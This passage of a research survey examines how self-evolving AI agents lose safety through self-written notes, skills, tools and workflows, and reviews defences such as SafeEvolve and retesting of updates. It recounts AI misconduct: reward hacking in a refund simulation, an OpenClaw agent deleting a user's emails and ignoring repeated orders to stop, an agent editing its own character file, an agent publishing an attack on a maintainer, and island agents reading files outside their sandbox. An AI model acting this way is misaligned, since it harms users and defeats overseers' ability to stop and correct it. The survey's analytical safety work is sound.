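The content of the notes mattered, not the length of the text. The researchers read the cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one and found that most of the notes described how to get something done, without suggesting when to stop. Some of the change again came from greater competence. In household tasks, 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, arose because the notes helped the agent format its output correctly and so finish a task it had previously failed.

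Safety can therefore erode even when people choose every task and every task is harmless. Tasks that the model writes itself could make the erosion worse. Shao and colleagues point out that developers who don't choose the training data have less opportunity to add examples of safe behaviour.

### Changes to memory, tools and workflows

Shao and colleagues also studied agents that change parts of themselves other than their network. People assigned the tasks in these experiments, so the results are about self-modification, not how agents choose goals.

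SE-Agent, a coding agent unrelated to SEAgent, distilled strategies from programming tasks over three rounds. With those strategies in its memory, its refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. In another experiment, agents built a tool for one task and could reuse it in a similar task where security mattered. They behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases, averaged over eight language models. Agents also failed to notice malicious code hidden in public software projects. When asked to turn such projects into tools, the most careful of six models refused only 7.3% of the time.

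Shao and colleagues then had a program called AFlow rearrange an agent's workflow to improve its coding score. The new workflow generated three answers and combined them. This seemingly harmless change carried a risk because the combining step favoured detailed answers, and more detailed malware is more harmful. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

Reward hacking appeared in a customer service simulation. The agent behaved well for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds earn high ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed. Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in which an agent's past ratings favoured a bad decision. In one, a medical agent whose record favoured reassurance told a gunshot victim to breathe deeply. Leading models, including GPT-5, followed the ratings against the interests of users or the business in more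 than 60% of cases, and none did so without the record of past ratings. The researchers invented these records, so the result measures how easily a misleading record can sway an agent, not how often an agent would build up such a record by itself.

*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) reports that reward hacking reached 48.1% among models trained to answer questions about images. It also describes a study in which agents acting in a simulator improved when they could see the simulator's criteria for success, but lost those gains once the criteria changed slightly. Such errors matter more in a self-improving system, because behavior that fools the scorer is carried into the next version of the agent. Python's check of an answer is hard to fool in this way, but SEAgent's judge should be easier to fool because it is a neural network.

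### Skills that carry harm into later tasks

An agent can also save a harmful procedure inside a useful one. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write skills, which are files of instructions for tasks they expect to meet again. In the paper's example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save this as the team's standard practice. Many tasks later, someone asks for the standard scripts on a new computer. The agent finds the skill, follows it and leaks the files, even though the new request was harmless.

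Mao and colleagues call this skill misevolution. It happens when an agent writes an unsafe skill, retrieves it for a later task, and causes harm by following it. To observe each step, they built a benchmark of 525 tasks in 25 sequences. Each sequence begins with 18 tasks, in alternating groups of three malicious tasks and three related harmless ones. The agent then faces three harmless tasks in a new session. Only the skill library carries over between tasks, so any harm in the new session must come from the library or the agent itself.

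The experiment tested 21 combinations of four agents and several methods for writing skills, all using the same language model. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in a new session, and 15 caused harm there, or 14 according to a second judge model. Writing skills made the agents more useful on harmless tasks in 15 combinations, but it also made them more likely to complete malicious tasks in 17.

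As a control, Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, and average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This is compatible with the finding by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues that notes on harmless tasks erode safety, because they counted how often agents obeyed harmful requests, while Mao and colleagues counted harm done during harmless ones. Harmless experience can make an agent more compliant without giving it anything harmful to repeat.

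Nine of the 21 tasks in each sequence were malicious, which is far more than most agents would meet in ordinary use. But even a few malicious tasks can increase harm. In two combinations that Mao and colleagues examined closely, the rate of harm was 16.0% with no malicious tasks, 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. The 16.0% is hard to reconcile with the 1.5% average, so the starting rate in these two cases may be unreliable.

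### Screening skills when the agent writes and reuses them

Mao and colleagues also built a defence, SafeEvolve, that works with any method an agent uses to write skills. When the agent proposes a skill, a critic reads the skill and its history, gives it a risk score from 0 to 1, and marks the unsafe passages. A second component can delete those passages or narrow a rule that is too broad, but it cannot add anything. The edited skill replaces the original only if it still loads and has a lower risk score. Otherwise the original enters the library with the critic's report attached.

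When the agent looks for a skill to use, the defence also ranks skills by their estimated usefulness minus their risk. If a task ends in harm, the defence marks every skill the agent retrieved for it, and it removes any skill with too many marks from the library.

Mao and colleagues tested SafeEvolve on one agent, OpenClaw, with two methods of writing skills. Harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. The new sessions contained 150 harmless tasks in total, so the percentages convert into whole numbers of tasks:

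| Defence | Tasks with harm | Tasks that retrieved an unsafe skill | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 53 | 80 |
| SafeEvolve | 6 | 13 | 61 |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 8 | 17 | 78 |
| SecureClaw | 7 | 37 | 90 |
| ClawKeeper | 11 | 38 | 89 |
| Ranking by usefulness only | 12 | 46 | 108 |

SafeEvolve-UP accepts an edited skill only if the agent can still do a set of harmless tasks with it, and this recovers most of the lost usefulness. SecureClaw, an existing tool that hardens OpenClaw with fixed rules, allowed one more harmful task than SafeEvolve but completed 29 more tasks. A version of SafeEvolve that received information about each skill's usefulness but not its safety still prevented harm in 20 of the 32 tasks. SafeEvolve's clearest advantage is that it keeps unsafe skills from coming back, which could matter more if the agent ran for longer than three tasks.

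None of these defences made the agent much better at refusing. The agent still completed 66% of the malicious tasks with SafeEvolve, compared with 70% without it.

### Filtering tasks and checking updates

Absolute Zero filters its tasks, but only for whether a program is safe to run. A stricter filter could also remove problems about malware or weapons. It would probably not stop the erosion that Shao and colleagues measured, because the problems in that study were harmless.

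Adding examples of refusal to an agent's experience addresses the cause more directly. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that notes about refusing harmful tasks reduced unsafe behaviour, but the agents then also refused harmless requests. Shao and colleagues gave the smaller general Absolute Zero model brief safety training after its self-training, which raised its HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%. A prompt telling SE-Agent to treat its memories as references and not as rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Another agent's refusal rate for malicious software projects rose from 7.3% to 69.0% when a prompt told it to assess projects before packaging them.

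A developer could also test each new version and keep it only if it passes. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that the details of such a check matter a great deal. The researchers had language models repeatedly edit programs that decide whether an action is permitted, to make them cheaper to run or easier to read. One edit, which passed every test, saved money by storing an earlier permission and checking again only when the user's access token changed. The researchers then changed the rules so that someone higher up could withdraw permission without changing the token, and the edited program kept allowing actions that were now forbidden.

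The original program checked permission every time and remained correct under the new rules. So the edits had introduced the weakness, even though people had chosen the goal of the edits and every edited program had passed the initial tests. This is an example of a safety certificate expiring, as Sheth and colleagues warned.

Zhang and colleagues followed 48 such histories in which the system kept an archive of programs and ran the one with the best score. When the system relied on old scores, it was still running an unsafe program after 60 edits in 22 histories, although each of those archives contained a correct one. Rescoring the archive with up-to-date tests reduced this number to zero, but three programs were still unsafe on separate tests that the system had never used.

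In a related experiment with 72 histories, checking only the program that the system would edit next left 22 unsafe programs running. Checking the program that was about to run removed all of them on the main tests. The system also needs a fallback for when no program passes. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposed replacements failed. Keeping the current program by default left the system unsafe in all 14, while returning to the original program made it safe in all 14. An old version can also fail under new rules, so Zhang and colleagues tried a fallback that retests old versions and pauses if none passes. In their main study, this fallback ended with fully correct programs that cost over 43% less to run, excluding the cost of testing.

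Developers could apply the same idea to a model that writes its own training tasks by testing its safety every ten steps, as Shao and colleagues did, and returning to an earlier version whenever the score fell. But Absolute Zero lost safety gradually. If developers accepted a drop of half a point from the previous version at each check, the score could fall by ten points over twenty updates. They would therefore have to compare every version with the original.

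### Safety with no human input

All of these safeguards depend on people at some stage to write tests, set thresholds or decide what counts as harm. Jiang's survey defines a self-evolving agent as one that, once started, operates without human intervention in its goals, actions, feedback or updates, so nobody can veto a change. Jiang notes that safety has eroded in every form of self-modification researchers have examined, and leaves open whether such an agent can preserve a safety property without human input. If it can't, autonomy as the survey defines it conflicts with safety.

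Jiang's definition allows people to prepare the loop before it starts. They could write safety tests, have the loop run them on every update, and make it pause when nothing passes. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, such tests would have worked until the permission rules changed, at which point the researchers supplied the new rules and new tests. A loop on its own would have had to detect that permission could now disappear without any change in the token. Until it did, the unsafe program would have kept passing the old tests.

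## Observations of agents left to decide what to do

The self-training models wrote their own tasks, but researchers still chose the formula that rewarded them for solving those tasks. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues removed the reward as well. They gave AI agents a simulated island, a body and somewhere to keep notes, and recorded what the agents did without an assigned objective.

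### Thirty hours on an island

Each agent was an ordinary coding assistant, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, connected to a simulated island. The island had raised platforms, including a high point called the Spire, and twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent received the position and shape of every object as text. It could walk, jump, and pick up, place and throw things. Thirteen agents started from identical conditions and ran for 30 hours each. Every hour, the program cleared the agent's working context and reset the island. Only the agent's files carried over, mainly a diary of events and a file of techniques and beliefs.

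The agents stacked towers, climbed, arranged cubes into pictures, and invented versions of basketball and bowling. They often added rules that nothing on the island required. One agent gave itself an hour to put a cube on all eleven platforms, and another circled a structure by hopping between eight cubes without touching the ground. A third looked back at its record of 50 juggling catches and realised that the cube had never really left its hands, so it cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. The tomato-watering agents did the opposite, but nothing rewarded the juggler for a high count, so we can learn little from its behaviour about agents that train on their own scores.

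The 13 agents behaved very differently. Eight reached the Spire, while agent 12 never stepped onto a raised platform. It drew a figure on the ground every hour for 25 hours, checking a list of earlier figures to avoid repeating one. The 13 runs are a rough version of the predictability test that Ecoffet and colleagues proposed, which compares copies of the same search. A supervisor who watched only agent 12 would have had a poor idea of what the other twelve would do.

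The agents had some direction from their instructions, which described a character who is naturally curious, gets bored easily and loves exploring. If an agent stopped, the program told it to continue doing whatever it wanted. Cloos and colleagues also cleared the context every hour, because they had found that agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. The setup therefore accounts for some of the agents' persistence. Five more agents ran with a shorter prompt that didn't include the character description. The researchers counted these agents' activities but excluded them from the main tests of learning.

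The researchers also compared models. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 each controlled five agents for 30 hours, and two smaller Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, each controlled 13 agents for ten hours. An AI judge rated how playful the Claude agents' episodes were. Over ten hours, Opus 4.7's total score was about five times Haiku 4.5's, so the choice of model strongly affects what an agent does when left alone.

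### What the agents learned and got wrong

After the 30 hours, the researchers gave the 13 agents four tasks, with an hour for each, and compared them with 13 fresh agents that had no notes:

| Measure | Fresh agents | Experienced agents |
|---|---|---|
| Built more than two five-block towers | 2 of 13 | 8 of 13 |
| Average number of objects put on the Spire | 3.5 | 10.3 |
| Failed to throw a block onto the Spire | More than half | 3 of 13 |
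| Height of tallest tower | Similar | Similar |

The network never changed, so any learning had to be in the notes, which the researchers confirmed by editing them. Agent 2 had discovered that throwing the rock hard enough produces new cubes. When the researchers erased every mention of this from its notes, its average fell from six towers to two, and its other scores stayed the same.

Some of the agents' notes were wrong. Agent 7 had written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. Erasing this belief made its tallest tower significantly taller. Two of the experienced agents built towers of only four blocks, shorter than any fresh agent's tower.

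Agents had instructions to mark uncertain claims and correct any belief they had disproved, but they rarely deleted anything. An agent that believes something is impossible has little reason to try it, so it may never learn otherwise. Agent 9 had recorded as fact that the rock could not be placed, but it happened to try again at a different height, succeeded, and used the rock to reach the Spire. False beliefs of this kind only made the agents less capable. A note that wrongly described a dangerous action as harmless could be much worse, because the agent might discover the mistake only by causing the harm.

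About half of the agents discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump goes much higher, because it picks up the speed of the jump. The island's designers didn't know this. An AI model had added the feature without being asked while writing the simulator's code. Designers who want to rule out dangerous goals in advance have to know what an environment makes possible, and these designers didn't fully know that even for one they had built.

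### The ring in the sea

In its fifth hour, agent 9 threw the ring gently to see how it would fly, and the ring landed a few metres away. The agent then threw it harder, and the ring flew over the edge of the island into the sea. Anything that falls into the water is lost until the program restores the island. The agent built a heart out of blocks as a memorial.

The agent had started with a small test before trying a larger one, as a cautious explorer should. SafeMDP also works outward from what is known to be safe, but its guarantee requires danger to increase gradually. Here the danger increases suddenly, because a throw only slightly harder than one that lands safely just short of the edge would lose the ring. The agent could not have learned this from the gentle throw, but it could have thrown toward the middle of the island instead.

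The ring was restored in less than an hour, and by the tenth hour the agent was using it as a basketball hoop. The hourly restoration served the same purpose as the reset action in the proofs by Tarbouriech and colleagues.

Recovering from mistakes without penalty can also teach agents bad habits. An agent that fell off the island reappeared at its starting point. Agent 9 used this to get inside the ring's hole by putting the ring at the starting point and walking off the edge. It then saved instructions for doing so again. A physical robot that followed those instructions near a cliff would destroy itself. Cloos and colleagues suggest letting agents play before they start work, as people do in childhood. If agents do play first, someone will have to check which of their techniques depend on being reset.

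### Choosing goals on a person's behalf

Unlike the island study, which had no human players, *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five language models in a game about brewing potions. On each turn, a player chose one of six potions as a goal, picked two or four ingredients in order, and found out whether the recipe was right. Some recipes shared hidden parts. After a short practice, players had 144 turns to try any potions they chose. They then took a surprise test on all six recipes. The people received no extra pay for learning the recipes, so any effort they made to learn them was largely their own choice.

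Each of the five models played a text version 50 times. One of them is Centaur, which its developers trained on psychology experiments to imitate people.

| Player | Correct during free choice | Correct in surprise test | Chose the same goal again | Goals in regular use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 1.1 |
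| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 1.1 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 4.1 |

The last column is converted from the entropy that Molinaro and colleagues reported, which measures how evenly a player spread its choices across goals. The converted value ranges from 1, for a player who never changed goal, to 6, for a player who used all six goals equally.

GPT-5 typically found one easy recipe and repeated it. Its median test score was about 17%, which is the score for knowing one recipe out of six. A rule based on learning progress would have dropped that potion as soon as the model had mastered it. Molinaro and colleagues call this behaviour reward hacking, but that seems too strong, since nobody had told the models to learn every recipe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's favourite goal in every run was the first potion on the list, and in most runs it never found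 a correct recipe during free choice.

On average, Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated goals and chose easy ones about as often as people did, so language models do not inevitably choose a narrow range of goals. But the model did not reproduce the differences between people. Nearly all of its runs ended with a perfect test score, while people's scores varied widely.

Changing the setup made little difference to most of the models' choices. When GPT-5 reasoned step by step, its test score rose to 32%, but it repeated its goal on 98% of turns. Telling models to act like the human participants had little effect. Replacing the potions with acrobatic moves raised Claude's success during free choice from 7% to 45%, though it still repeated its goal 96% of the time. The main experiment ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning effort, and newer models might choose differently. However, the conclusions held when GPT-5.4,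 a later model, played the on-screen version that people had used.

Someone who let a model like GPT-5 plan their practice would learn little, despite succeeding often. In this game, people succeeded less than half as often as GPT-5 but scored nearly three times as high on the test. Because runs of the same model behave alike, many people who relied on it could end up with the same narrow goals. The same concern applies to learning systems that use a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, because their designers assume the model's judgement resembles a person's.

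Molinaro and colleagues point out that resembling people isn't always desirable. A learner might prefer Gemini's choices, which led to better test scores than people's own. They also mention that the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, suspended its chatbot Tessa after it suggested harmful weight-loss goals to people with eating disorders. No potion in the game could hurt anyone, so the experiment can't show how often a model would choose a harmful goal.

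### Two reports about deployed agents

Sheth and colleagues support their warnings with two incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to services such as email. The evidence is good for one incident and poor for the other.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, asked her agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. The agent ran commands to delete every email from before February 15 that was not on a keep list. Within three minutes, Yue asked what it was doing and then told it three times to stop. It carried on, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. Willison (2026) quotes her posts and describes her screenshot of the conversation.

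Yue said that her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent shortens its earlier context to save space, and that her instruction was lost in the process. According to Fortune (2026), the same setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. In a later post, which appears in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find and didn't know if she had missed one. Losing the original instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later orders to stop.

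It isn't clear how much the agent deleted. Fortune reports that Yue lost her entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete emails. Either way, Yue had assigned the agent to sort her inbox, and it mishandled the task. An agent that sets its own goals could lose a rule in the same way, and it would have to keep the rule from one goal to the next.

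In the second incident, according to Sheth and colleagues, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to SOUL.md, the file that describes the agent's character. Nobody noticed the change in behaviour for two weeks. Sheth and colleagues' only source is a CrewClaw post about agent permissions, and there appears to be no first-hand account. Even if the report is accurate, the agent may not have chosen to schedule the job. ClawHub's *Self-Improving Agent v3* describes an OpenClaw add-on that sets up a nightly job to rewrite the agent's files. An owner could install something similar without realising what it would change.

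There is better evidence that agents reorganise themselves in harmless ways. In Code Reclaimers' *Running OpenClaw*, an operator describes an agent that wrote two new skills, set up scripts to process an inbox, and documented its own configuration, all inside its own folder. The agent modified itself, as in the memory and tool changes behind misevolution, but this doesn't show an agent choosing a harmful goal.

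### An agent that attacked a critic

Another OpenClaw case, which has first-hand accounts from both sides, comes closer to showing that. An agent called MJ Rathbun offered code to Matplotlib, an open-source library for drawing graphs. After Matplotlib rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers. Shambaugh described what happened in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

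The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to The Decoder, the operator wanted to find out whether an agent could contribute to open-source projects without human help, and denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. If this is true, the agent had an assigned purpose but came up with the attack on its own.

However, an anonymous operator has an obvious reason to blame the agent. The agent's instructions also included the line "Don't stand down", and the operator could not say which model had introduced or changed some of the lines. Nobody has established whether a person or the agent wrote "Don't stand down". If a person did, the attack looks more like a response to a badly chosen instruction, but if the agent did, the line would be a first-hand example of the kind of self-editing that Sheth and colleagues reported.

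### Mistaking the real world for a test

Shambaugh reports that MJ Rathbun ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. This protected the operator's personal data but not Shambaugh, because the agent could still publish on the internet.

In early runs by Cloos and colleagues, the island agents also accessed files outside the island. Some read the simulator's source code, and some found other agents' runs and began to interact with them. Others worked out from the names and layout of nearby folders that they were in an experiment, and started writing notes about what it was testing. The researchers then blocked access to everything except the island and each agent's own files.

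An agent can also be wrong about whether it is in a sandbox. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes models that were given tasks in what was supposed to be a simulation but were connected to the internet by mistake. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

Those models had not chosen their own goals, but the same mistake could be worse for an agent that sets its own. People build sandboxes so that agents can try things that would be unacceptable elsewhere. If the isolation fails and the agent still believes that nothing around it is real, it has no reason to be more careful. Designers therefore need to enforce the isolation from outside and test it, rather than just tell the agent that it is offline. They could also keep some limits inside the sandbox, such as a ban on using any passwords the agent finds.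 The agent would learn a little less, but an isolation failure would do less damage.

A properly isolated test can still miss a problem. Yue's test inbox kept her real email safe for weeks, but by her account it was too small to trigger compaction. Compaction, which caused the failure, first occurred when the agent was able to delete her real emails.

### Why these cases give no rate of harm

Publicly reported incidents don't show how often deployed agents cause harm, because nobody knows how many agents are running, how many hours they have run, or how many failures their owners never reported. Yue's case became known because she posted about it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of such agents, acknowledges that there is little evidence about how agents fail when they run continuously and can modify themselves.

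The island study gives an exact count of agents, but there were only 13. If the researchers had put a fragile object on the island and none of the agents had broken it, the true share of agents that would break it could still be as high as 21%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The island also contained no people and nobody else's property, so a careless agent and a careful one could have produced the same record.

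An experimenter could change that by adding a structure that belongs to someone else and leaving any damage in place when the hour ends. Some agents would learn from their instructions who owned the structure, and others would have to work it out. The experimenter could then count how many agents damaged it while pursuing their own goals, and compare those that knew about the owner with those that did not. With enough agents, this would give a rate of harm for that island and show whether knowing about the owner changed it.
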